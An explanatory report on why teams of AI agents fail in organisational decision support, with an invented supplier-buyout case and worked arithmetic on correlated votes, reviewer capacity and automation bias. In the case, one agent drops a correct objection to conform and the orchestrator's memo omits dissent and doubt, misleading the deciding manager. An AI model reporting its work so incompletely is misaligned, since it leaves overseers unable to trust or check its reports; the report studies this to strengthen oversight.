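# How Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail in Organisational Decision Support

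## What teams of AI agents do for decision-makers and how they fail

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that learns from huge quantities of text to produce text) running in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web search or a database query, observes the result and continues. This loop lets the system try another approach when one fails, which a chatbot cannot do in a single reply. Definitions of an agent vary, and the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* sets out their common features. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, bases its definition on the loop.

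A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that pass work or messages to each other on a common task. Two copies of the same model count as two agents if each works from its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. Many systems also have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the task among other agents and combines their results. The agents' proposals go to a decision owner, the person with formal authority to approve or reject them.

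Multi-agent systems are newer in organisations than the amount written about them suggests. When Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that most had several agents but rarely deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding tools, which already start worker agents for parts of a job. But software suppliers are also building agents into everyday office programs, so a manager may receive the work of a multi-agent system that nobody in her company designed.

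### Common arrangements

In a pipeline, agents work one after another, each on what the previous one produced. Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft's office software, has a short pipeline called Critique. Microsoft says that OpenAI's GPT model writes a report and Anthropic's Claude model reviews it before the user sees it. Pipelines are most vulnerable at the first step. Reid and colleagues cite a measurement by Barrak on a chain of planner, executor and critic, in which a flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

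In a team with an orchestrator and specialists, the orchestrator splits the question, gives each part to an agent with suitable tools or instructions, and merges the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same institute, points out that the specialists generally do not see the whole task. If the orchestrator divides it badly, no specialist has the information to notice.

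A panel puts the same question to several agents, which then discuss it, vote on it, or both. Researcher's Model Council is a panel in which several research agents answer the same question without discussion and the user compares their responses. A panel's value depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated, meaning that the members get the same questions wrong.

Developers can now get these arrangements more or less ready-made. Microsoft's documentation for its agent toolkit lists five patterns: sequential, concurrent, handoff, group chat and "magentic". Microsoft announced in July 2026 that all five were stable (*Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0*). In the magentic pattern, the developer supplies a goal, a manager agent and a set of specialist agents, and the manager decides how the specialists work. The people who set up such a system therefore do not know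 in advance which agent will do what, which matters if somebody later has to trace a mistake.

### Why organisations use several agents

The simplest argument for using several agents is speed, because five agents can read five sets of documents at once. Agents can also specialise. An agent that deals only with contracts can have its own instructions, tools and access rights, and departments can automate their work separately before they connect it. The most important argument for decisions is cross-checking. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe the premise that agents exchange evidence and challenge one another, so that the group catches what a single model would miss. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) takes this idea furthest and seeks reliability through redundancy and consensus instead of through better individual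 agents.

Companies report gains from teams of agents. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes a test of Researcher with Critique, in which a second model reviews a draft. The test used DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten domains. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's Deep Research, the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. This was a relative gain of 13.88%, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50. The standard error was 1.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Microsoft was testing its own product against a rival's, and it did not compare one agent with two under like conditions. The second model also uses additional computation, which might have helped a single agent just as much.

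Several research groups have tried to separate the effect of using a team from the effect of generating more reasoning text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents and teams given the same budget of reasoning text, on questions that require several linked facts. Across three model families, the single agent matched or beat the team. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing a message can never add information about its original subject. An agent that receives another agent's summary has at most the information the summary preserves, while a single agent still has all the original information. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of a long text. Where it does not, Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive.

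*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) found much the same for a team of planner, executor and critic. With equal numbers of model calls, the team's advantage was 0.015, well within noise, and with two to three times the computation it only matched the single agent. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reported results that favoured multi-agent systems. Asking one model repeatedly and taking the most common answer reached 68.7% accuracy at best. Agents that debated reached 70.0%, and a layered design in which later agents combine earlier drafts reached 71.4%, with comparable though not exactly equal computation.

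*PACE* (2026) collected 360 comparisons between multi-agent systems and a single agent sampled several times. The multi-agent systems did better in 24% of them and scored about 5 percentage points lower on average, or about 4 points lower without one study that supplied a large share of the comparisons. Results also differ by task. *PACE* cites a study in which teams did better at financial retrieval, where agents can search in parallel, and worse at planning, where each step depends on the last. Much decision support combines gathering facts, which is easy to divide among agents, with weighing them against one another, which is hard to divide.

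### An example: buying a supplier

Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to buy its pump supplier. Five analyst agents examine the supplier's accounts, contracts, factories, market and management. Each writes a report, reads the other four and revises its recommendation. The orchestrator, the agent that assigned the work, then condenses the reports into a two-page memo. One manager reads the memo and decides whether to approve the purchase.

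The case is invented, but its set-up is common. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) describes the typical multi-agent trading system as a manager agent overseeing specialised analyst agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a design for a team of investment-research agents, and *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) applies the approach to pre-investment checks, using figures from an official company register.

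The first problem is oversight saturation, in which agents produce more than their human reviewers can examine properly. Each analyst report runs to forty pages and cites sixty documents, and the manager has one afternoon to review them all. Checking 300 citations at five minutes each would take 25 hours, so she reads the memo and occasionally opens a report. Reid and colleagues note that oversight saturation can persist unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. If the last ten memos were sound, the manager has had no sign that she wasn't really checking them.

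Now the supplier has issued a press release announcing that its largest customer has renewed its contract for five years. The accounts agent builds the release into its revenue forecast. The market agent cites a trade magazine that reprinted it, and the management agent cites an interview in which the chief executive repeated it. The memo lists three sources for one claim by an interested party. False corroboration means counting reports as separate support when they all derive from one source.

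The contracts agent, meanwhile, has found a clause that lets the customer leave after twelve months. In its first draft, it recommends against the purchase. After reading four favourable reports, it recommends in favour and omits the clause. Conformity bias, an agent's tendency to move towards other agents' answer whether or not it is right, has turned a four-to-one split into false consensus, and the memo records that all five analysts support the deal. Similar failures occur in tests. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a study by Gu and colleagues of 3,600 medical cases and six multi-agent designs, in which groups suppressed correct minority opinions in 24 to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset, and sometimes lost key evidence before reaching the final answer.

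A year later the customer leaves, and the manager cannot tell the board why she did not see it coming. The logs show that the clause was in one draft and missing from the next, but they do not establish what caused the loss. The accounts agent relied on a press release, the contracts agent dropped a correct objection, and the summarising agent followed its instructions to use only final drafts. Causal attribution means finding which agent and which step produced an outcome, and Reid and colleagues distinguish several ways it can fail. The record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable on their own. The board can still hold the manager responsible for the decision she signed, but she had the authority to make it without the capacity to understand it,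 a condition some writers call a responsibility vacuum.

These failures make one another worse. The manager trusted the unanimous vote because she could not read the reports. Had the memo shown four in favour and one against, she would have known to spend her afternoon on the contracts, so the agents' convergence removed the information that could have made a short review useful. Because she relied on their agreement when she signed, she had no reasons of her own to give the board. Adding a sixth agent to check the other five would give her another report to read, and if it runs on the same model, it may well miss what they missed. Its approval would then make a bad memo look safer.

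### Telling a multi-agent failure from a single-agent one

Not every failure in a multi-agent system is caused by using several agents. A useful test is whether the failure would have happened, or been as bad, with one agent. The two parts of this test match a distinction that Reid and colleagues (2025) make between failures that exist only because agents interact and familiar failures that interaction makes more or less likely.

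If the accounts agent reads revenue of 10.5 million as 105 million, that is a single-agent error. It becomes a multi-agent failure when the market agent and the summarising agent build on the wrong figure and the damage grows at each handoff. False consensus is the clearest multi-agent failure because it involves agreement between agents, although sampling one agent five times can create a similar illusion. False corroboration is less clear. A single agent could also count the press release three times, but it would have all three documents in view, whereas each analyst in the supplier case saw only one. Oversight saturation is a matter of degree, since one agent can write more than a manager can read and five make it worse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it against other evidence, can occur with just one agent.

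Applying the test properly means comparing the team with a single agent that gets the same documents and the same amount of computation, which companies seldom do. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Microsoft and two universities, offers criteria for working from the record instead. An investigator must identify the point at which agents interacted, show that it introduced, amplified, authorised or preserved the violation, show that the requirement was actually broken at the end, and cite the recorded steps that connect the interaction to the violation. In the paper's running example, several customer-service agents each issue a credit within their own limit but together exceed the company's cap. Ma and colleagues stress that a broken cap alone doesn't show that interaction was responsible, because a single agent could also break it.

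The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. A checking agent that passes another agent's error has preserved it, which meets the criteria in *EAIR*. But if a single agent would have made the same error with the same result, the team did no additional harm. The comparison with a single agent is more useful to a company deciding whether to use a team, while the criteria are better for repairing an existing one.

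### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how little a fifth vote adds when agents' errors overlap, but how much real agents' errors overlap has to be measured. Experiments can measure this and can change one feature at a time, including the number of agents. Most of them use questions with known answers, whereas a decision about whether to buy a supplier has no known answer. The 2025 study by Reid and colleagues treats this as a problem of external validity, because an agent's behaviour in a stylised game may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a real negotiation.

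Experiments on people are the only direct way to learn whether a manager trusts five agreeing agents more than one. However, many studies of automation bias test a single tool, so applying their results to teams of agents requires an inference. Field data and surveys describe real work and its volume, but they often do not record whether one agent or several produced a document. Survey answers also depend on what respondents noticed.

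A documented case proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and sometimes establishes who had to answer for it. Documented cases can't show how often failures happen, because undiscovered failures are never documented. Tests of countermeasures come closest to what a manager needs to know, if they report the drawbacks of a measure as well as what it prevented. For example, a check that catches every false consensus by sending all five reports back to the manager doesn't solve her problem.

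## Theory of agreement: why many agents can be worth little more than one

In the supplier case, the manager treated support from five analyst agents as much stronger evidence than support from one. She would have been right under conditions such as those the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Later work on juries, surveys and forecasts shows how much less agreement is worth when those conditions do not hold.

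### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a group that settles a yes/no question by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two premises. The first is that every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. The second is that voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one is right doesn't change the chance that another is. If both premises hold, the majority's chance of being right grows with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 94.2% with five and 98.8% with eleven.

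The gain from majority voting comes from errors cancelling out. A majority vote of five agents is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong on the same question, which rarely happens when their errors are independent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that voters who don't talk to each other are not necessarily independent, because their votes can have common causes. For example, jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same lying witness. Likewise, five agents that never exchange a message may have the same training or have read the same misleading document. When one of them errs, the others are then more likely to err too.

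### The effective number of opinions

The correlation coefficient ρ (rho) measures this overlap. For two agents that are each right with probability p,

ρ = (probability that both are right − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

If two agents are each right with probability p and are independent, both are right with probability p², and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1. Two independent agents with 80% accuracy are both right 64% of the time. If they are both right 72% of the time instead, ρ is (0.72 − 0.64)/(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.5.

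To see what correlation does to a group, score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and average the scores of n agents. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of this average, which measures how much it fluctuates between questions, as p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent agents it would be just p(1 − p)/n. The effective number is the number of independent agents whose average would fluctuate equally:

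effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) takes the formula from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it to correct for similarity among the people sampled. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits Boland and Ladha with the version for correlated votes.

When ρ is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. The inequality n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ≤ 1/ρ simplifies to ρ ≤ 1, which holds for any correlation. With ρ at 0.5, five agents count as 1.67 independent ones, ten as 1.82 and a hundred as 1.98, and no number of agents counts as more than two. Even a ρ of 0.1 limits the effective number to ten.

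In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that for numerical estimates, too, a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggests that ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent ones. This corresponds to a ρ between about 0.26 and 0.44 in the formula.

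Researchers differ on what ρ should be when a company runs one model several times. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat independent samples as having a ρ of 0 by construction, which makes sense for a single fixed question, where each run is like another toss of the same coin. But some questions are harder than others, and all the runs tend to fail on the same ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* therefore treats the runs as correlated. This view is more useful for a manager because she doesn't know whether the model usually gets her question wrong. If it does, more runs make it more likely that the majority answer is wrong.

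### A worked example

Suppose that five agents each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If all five give the same answer, how likely is it to be right?

If the agents are independent, all five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.32768 and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability

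0.32768 / (0.32768 + 0.00032) = 0.999.

Now suppose that half the time all five share one draw, so that a single 80% chance determines every agent's answer. The other half of the time they are independent. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but two agents are now both right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 72% of the time, so ρ is 0.5. The probabilities of unanimous answers become

all right: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.32768 = 0.56384

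all wrong: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.00032 = 0.10016

and a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.56384 / 0.66400 = 0.849, or about 85%.

A manager who assumes the agents err independently is thus 99.9% confident in a unanimous answer that is right 85% of the time. She expects about one unanimous answer in a thousand to be wrong, but about one in seven is.

More agents would not help her here. If twenty agents all agreed under the same conditions, their answer would be right 80.2% of the time, hardly more often than one agent's. Twenty agents answering independently would almost never all agree, so when all twenty do agree, the shared draw is nearly always the reason.

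### Three causes of lost independence

In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions of independent opinion and argue that the right one depends on how people interact and form their views. The cause of a correlation between opinions also matters in practice, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

**Shared models and prompts.** Agents built on one model share gaps in knowledge and habits of reasoning. If all five analysts have learned that long contracts are safe, they will all overlook termination clauses. Common instructions have a similar effect. If the orchestrator asks every analyst to explain why the supplier is a good fit, their agreement partly reflects the question. Reid and colleagues recommend checking which agents share a base model, training data or prompting strategy, and varying these where the system relies on consensus.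 How strongly the errors of real models overlap is an empirical question.

**Shared sources.** Different models can still read the same press release. Suppose the manager thinks such an announcement is four times as likely when the contract renewal is genuine as when it is not. Starting from even odds, one announcement makes the renewal 80% likely. If she treats three reports of it as three independent announcements, she multiplies the odds by four three times, reaching 64 to 1, or 98.5% confidence. This is false corroboration, and it can happen even when every agent quotes its source correctly. Ma and colleagues list it as an interaction risk and say that combining evidence must preserve source independence.

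Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that votes in courtrooms and many expert panels have a common cause, the shared evidence. A larger jury may interpret this evidence better, but it cannot correct misleading evidence. Similarly, if the press release was false, replacing one analyst's model wouldn't help the manager, who needs a source that doesn't depend on the supplier.

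**Influence during discussion.** Agents that start out independent can stop being so once they see one another's answers. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can happen even when everyone reasons well. In their models, people decide in turn, and each has some private evidence and can see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. At some point it becomes rational for people to ignore their own evidence and follow the others, which is called an information cascade.

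Suppose each of the five agents has private evidence that is right 80% of the time, and an agent whose evidence conflicts with a single earlier answer follows its own evidence. The first two agents say yes. The third agent's evidence points to no, but the two earlier answers outweigh it and yes is still 80% likely to be right, so the third agent also says yes. It would have said yes whatever its evidence, so its answer gives the fourth agent no new information, and the fourth faces the same choice. All five say yes, but only the first two agents' evidence has affected the result. The unanimous answer is right 94.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% if all five had agreed after answering independently.

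Conformity bias makes this worse, because an agent may give way even when its own evidence is stronger. Bertalanič and Fortuna model the effect by assuming that each round of discussion removes a fixed share of the remaining disagreement. If ρ starts at 0.3 and each round removes 30%, two rounds raise ρ to about 0.66 and reduce the effective number of five agents from 2.3 to 1.4. In their model, seeing four colleagues' answers once has roughly the same effect as seeing one colleague's answer in each of four rounds. In the opinion-leader model, voters sometimes follow a single leader instead of their own judgement. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) extends this model to questions with more than two answers. An orchestrator that tells its specialists its provisional view could act as such a leader.

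Discussion can also improve the answer if agents exchange evidence as well as conclusions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that an agent with a correct step can show its reasoning for others to verify. If the five agents pooled all their private evidence and each adopted the answer that most of it supported, every agent would be right 94.2% of the time. They would also always agree, so their effective number would be one. The manager should then trust the answer more than a single agent's original view, but she should not treat the five matching votes as additional evidence.

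### How a summary adds confidence without evidence

A summary can make its reader more confident than the original reports would, even though it contains no additional evidence. This happens when the summarising agent leaves out information the reader needs to judge how much to believe.

An orchestrator can lose the analysts' doubts and disagreements when it summarises their work. Suppose the purchase makes sense only if the customer stays, the factory passes inspection and the price of steel holds, and the analysts consider these conditions independent and each 90% likely. The probability that all three will hold is about 73%. If the orchestrator turns each "probably" into a plain statement, the memo's conclusion will seem to follow from three facts. The orchestrator can also leave out dissent. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, a three-to-two majority is also right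 80% of the time. "The analysts recommend the purchase" accurately describes that vote, but a reader who thinks all five agreed will infer a 99.9% chance that they are right.

Losing the sources also prevents the reader from discovering that they overlap. A reader told only that several sources confirm the renewal can't trace the three citations back to one press release. Ma and colleagues list what a handoff or summary must preserve, including a claim's status (such as established or suspected), its source and how complete the evidence is. They treat keeping dissent visible as a separate requirement for review. Later experiments measure how often agents break such requirements.

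The receiving agent may add to the problem. Reid and colleagues describe handoffs in which the sender omits something important and the receiver fills the gap with an assumption instead of asking. In their example, an assistant passes on an accurate travel request without a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket departing from the wrong city. The finished booking doesn't show which details were guesses. In a chain of analysts, an agent can similarly treat another agent's assumption as fact.

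### Why people count the same evidence twice

A reader could correct for all this if she knew where the reports overlapped and took the overlap into account. Many people fail to account for it even when they know exactly where it is, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, produced estimates of equal quality. One group saw the four estimates directly. The other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Since participants could work out the original estimates from the averages, both groups had the same information. Before starting, everyone had to answer control questions about how the figures they would see were produced.

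In one task, the first group saw four computers' estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers is the original estimate averaged with computer A's 12. A simple average of these is 9.88, which gives computer A a weight of 62.5% instead of the correct 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of ten such tasks, the two groups' answers differed significantly, in the direction that double counting would produce.

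Enke and Zimmermann scored people from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap between messages) to 1 (made no correction). The median score was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 without, with 47 people in each group. Most people scored near 0 or 1 because they either undid the averages or ignored the problem. Tripling the payments made people work longer but did not reduce the error.

The main difficulty was noticing the overlap. The error disappeared when there were only two computers and two messages, but returned when participants received four messages based on the same two computers, although the arithmetic was no harder. Most participants answered correctly when they switched between overlapping and separate estimates and the instructions drew attention to the difference.

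These results come from people reading numbers, and people may treat written advice from AI agents differently, which later experiments examine. But a manager with five long reports has more messages than these participants did, and unlike them she has no diagram of how the messages overlap. Correlation neglect exaggerates whatever the common source suggests, so participants' errors went in both directions, not only towards optimism. When the common source is the supplier's own press release, the errors are likely to favour the purchase.

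### What correlated agents are still worth

Correlated agents still help if their errors partly differ. In the example with the shared draw, one agent is right 80% of the time and a majority of five is right 87% of the time, a gain of about 7 points, compared with 14 if the agents were independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the jury theorem in which voters share misleading evidence on some questions but are more often competent than not. Larger groups still do better in this version, though their accuracy levels off below 100%.

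Using different models should lower ρ, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) shows that the benefit depends on how the system chooses among the answers. If the system can recognise the best answer, even a weak agent is worth adding, because it will sometimes be right when the others are wrong. If the system chooses almost at random, adding that agent only lowers the average quality.

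Disagreement also remains informative, but its meaning depends on why the agents are correlated. The table compares the two cases above with a third, in which the agents never share a draw but some questions are harder than others for all of them. The third case uses the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, with the same 80% accuracy and ρ of 0.5.

| | Independent | Shared draw half the time | Varying difficulty |
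|---|---|---|---|
| How often all five agree | 33% | 66% | 67% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 99.9% | 85% | 91% |
| Four-to-one majority is right | 98.5% | 98.5% | 69% |
| Majority vote is right overall | 94% | 87% | 82% |

When agents sometimes share a single draw, a four-to-one vote is more reliable than a unanimous one. The dissent proves that the agents did not share a draw this time, so each vote counts as independent evidence. The manager should therefore check unanimous answers most carefully. When questions vary in difficulty instead, a dissent suggests that the question is hard and the majority is less reliable, so the manager should check divided answers most carefully.

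### What the model leaves out

The effective number describes how much the average vote fluctuates, but doesn't by itself give the probability that an answer is right. Both correlated cases in the table have a ρ of 0.5 and an effective number of 1.67, yet a unanimous answer is right 85% of the time in one and 91% in the other. The manager also can't estimate ρ from a single memo. She would need many questions with known answers that resemble hers, and few companies have such a set for acquisitions.

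These results also depend on the even prior odds. If only one in ten candidate suppliers were worth buying, unanimous approval from independent agents would still be right 99% of the time, but with the shared draw it would be right only 38% of the time.

Many tasks also have more than two possible answers. Independent agents that miscalculate a revenue forecast will usually produce different wrong figures, so agreement on one exact figure is better evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer, unless they all copied the figure from the same source. Some decisions have no agreed standard of correctness. If the board wants growth while the manager wants a secure supply of pumps, the analysts can all agree on an answer even though nobody has properly defined the question.

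Finally, the model includes votes but not the reasons for them. The contracts agent based its objection on a clause, and anyone could have checked whether the contract contained it. If the manager had read the clause, four votes in favour should not have outweighed it.

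## Theory of review and responsibility: why output exceeds what people can check and answer for

The manager in the supplier case needed to find one clause among far more material than she could read. Her chances of finding it fall when the company adds agents but no reviewers, and it becomes harder to say who should answer for the result.

### Review as a capacity problem

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reduces oversight saturation to one inequality. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the time that one proper check takes, and C the time reviewers have. They can check everything properly only if

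V × L ≤ C.

When V × L is larger than C, reviewers must skip some items or check each one less thoroughly, so they catch a smaller share of the defects. If a share p of the items is defective and reviewers catch a share d of the defects, Vp(1 − d) defects get through.

Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and needs twenty minutes to check a memo properly, so she can check 24 memos a day. Suppose also that one memo in ten is defective and that a proper check catches 90% of defects. If one agent writes 12 memos a day, an average of 1.2 are defective. The reviewer has time to check them all and misses an average of 0.12 defects a day, or about one every eight working days.

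Now the company runs eight agents, which write 96 memos a day. She checks 24 at random and approves the other 72 unread. The 24 contain 2.4 defects, of which she misses 0.24. The 72 contain 7.2 defects, which all get through. In total, 7.44 defects get through each day, 62 times as many as before, for eight times the output.

| Agents | Memos a day | Properly checked | Sound memos | Defects let through |
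|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 10.8 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 21.6 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 36 | 24 | 32.4 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 96 | 24 | 86.4 | 7.44 |

Each of the first two agents adds 0.12 undetected defects a day, and each agent from the third onward adds 1.2. The company would see little sign of this change, because the number of defects the reviewer finds only doubles, from 1.08 a day with one agent to 2.16 with eight. Naito makes the general point that institutions react to the errors they observe.

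The figure of 62 depends heavily on the 90% catch rate. If the reviewer caught only 60% of defects, 0.48 defects would go undetected with one agent and 8.16 with eight, 17 times as many. But at any catch rate above zero, undetected defects rise faster than output once she runs out of time.

The additional output also has value. Eight agents produce 75.6 more sound memos a day than one agent, and 7.32 more undetected defective ones. Once the reviewer is at capacity, the company gains nine sound memos for each additional defective one, because 90% of unchecked memos are sound. Leaving aside what the agents cost to run, those extra memos are worth having if a defective memo does less than nine times as much harm as a sound one does good. That may well be true of summaries of competitors' prices, but it is unlikely to be true of advice on buying companies.

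Twenty minutes may also be too short for a proper check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that reviewers cannot reliably catch agents' errors from the output alone. To oversee an agent, a person has to follow its plans, its choice of tools and its exchanges with other components. If this takes an hour per memo, the reviewer can check only eight memos a day, fewer than a single agent writes.

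### Checking a sample or skimming everything

The reviewer could instead spend five minutes on each of the 96 memos. If her chance of catching a defect is proportional to her reading time, she catches 22.5% of defects and misses 7.44 on average, the same as with the sample.

Skimming does better when reviewers can find most defects in the first few minutes, as with a total that doesn't add up. If a skim catches 40% of defects, 5.76 get through. Skimming does worse when finding a defect takes long reading, as when a clause on page 30 undermines a forecast in another report. If a skim catches 5%, 9.12 get through.

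A random sample also lets the reviewer estimate how many of the unread memos are defective. It leaves a clear record of which memos she read, provided the company lets her mark the others as unchecked. If she skims all 96 memos instead, they all carry the same approval, and nobody can tell later how closely she read any of them.

Naito cites a study of patent examiners in which some promotions reduced the hours an examiner had for each application. After these promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid. A manager who responded to time pressure in the same way would approve more purchases.

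### When triage changes the result

Triage means choosing which memos to check instead of picking them at random. If the 24 memos the reviewer checks contain a share s of all the day's defects, then

defects let through = 9.6 × (1 − 0.9s).

Random choice puts 25% of the defects in front of her (s = 25%), and 7.44 defects get through. A sorting rule that puts half of the defects in front of her reduces that number to 5.28, and a perfect rule reduces it to 0.96. That is still eight times as many as with one agent, so even with perfect triage, undetected defects grow in proportion to output.

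The reviewer can instead sort memos by importance. Suppose 12 of the 96 memos concern decisions that the company can't reverse, and the reviewer checks all of these and a random 12 of the rest. The total number of missed defects is still 7.44, because important memos are no more likely to be defective than others, but only 0.12 of those defects now affect irreversible decisions. Reid and colleagues suggest this kind of triage, in which automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are irreversible, novel or uncertain.

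A bad rule for choosing which memos to review is worse than no rule. If the company sends the reviewer only the memos on which agents disagreed, and the agents' worst mistakes are ones they share, the defects will be concentrated in the unanimous memos, which she never opens. At s = 10%, 8.74 defects get through.

Naito also describes a dilemma about who should do the sorting. An AI system that judges which items deserve attention can make the same kind of mistakes that review should catch, while people who do the judging use up the time they were trying to save. The lost time may be acceptable. If the reviewer spends a minute sorting each memo, she has time left for about 19 checks instead of 24. She then checks as many defective memos as she would without sorting if 12.5% of the memos she picks are defective, compared with 10% of all memos.

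### Hiring, better models and growth

Naito also models a review load that grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. The load must eventually overtake capacity. If load grows 30% a year and there is no further hiring, doubling the number of reviewers at the start delays this by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before load overtakes capacity.

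Naito calls the capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to settings where anyone may submit work, such as a patent office. He excludes cases such as a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload. A company that runs its own agents is closer to the hospital, since it can switch off agents or hire more reviewers. Saturation inside a company is therefore largely the company's own choice, though perhaps not a deliberate one if the agents arrived with an office software update.

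More accurate agents would also help, but the defect rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.16% for eight agents to let through as few defects as one does now. Naito adds that accurate output also creates work, since somebody must act on each accepted item. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert as errors become rarer, which research on automation gives reason to doubt.

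### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the usual definition by Mosier and colleagues. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation. The manager made an omission error if she never looked for a termination clause because the memo did not mention one. She would have made a commission error if she had seen the clause and approved the purchase anyway because the memo recommended it.

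The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists could see the mammograms themselves, so lack of access to the evidence does not explain their mistakes. However, the suggestions appeared to come from a single tool, so the experiment did not test whether several agreeing agents would have more influence.

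Reliable systems make people less watchful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises experiments in which people detected more failures when the automation failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. This undermines the assumption of a constant 90% catch rate. If better agents halve the defect rate to 5% and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 80%, she still misses 0.12 defects a day from each agent.

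People are also more likely to miss errors when they have several tasks at once, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. They defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Both conditions apply to the manager.

Researchers disagree about whether warning people about automation bias helps. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals. But *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites a flight-simulator experiment in which participants did better after researchers explained automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Crews of two or more did no better than individuals,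 which suggests that a second signature on the memo might add little.

Not every study finds that people adopt what an AI system suggests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The comparison doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a serious chatbot error.

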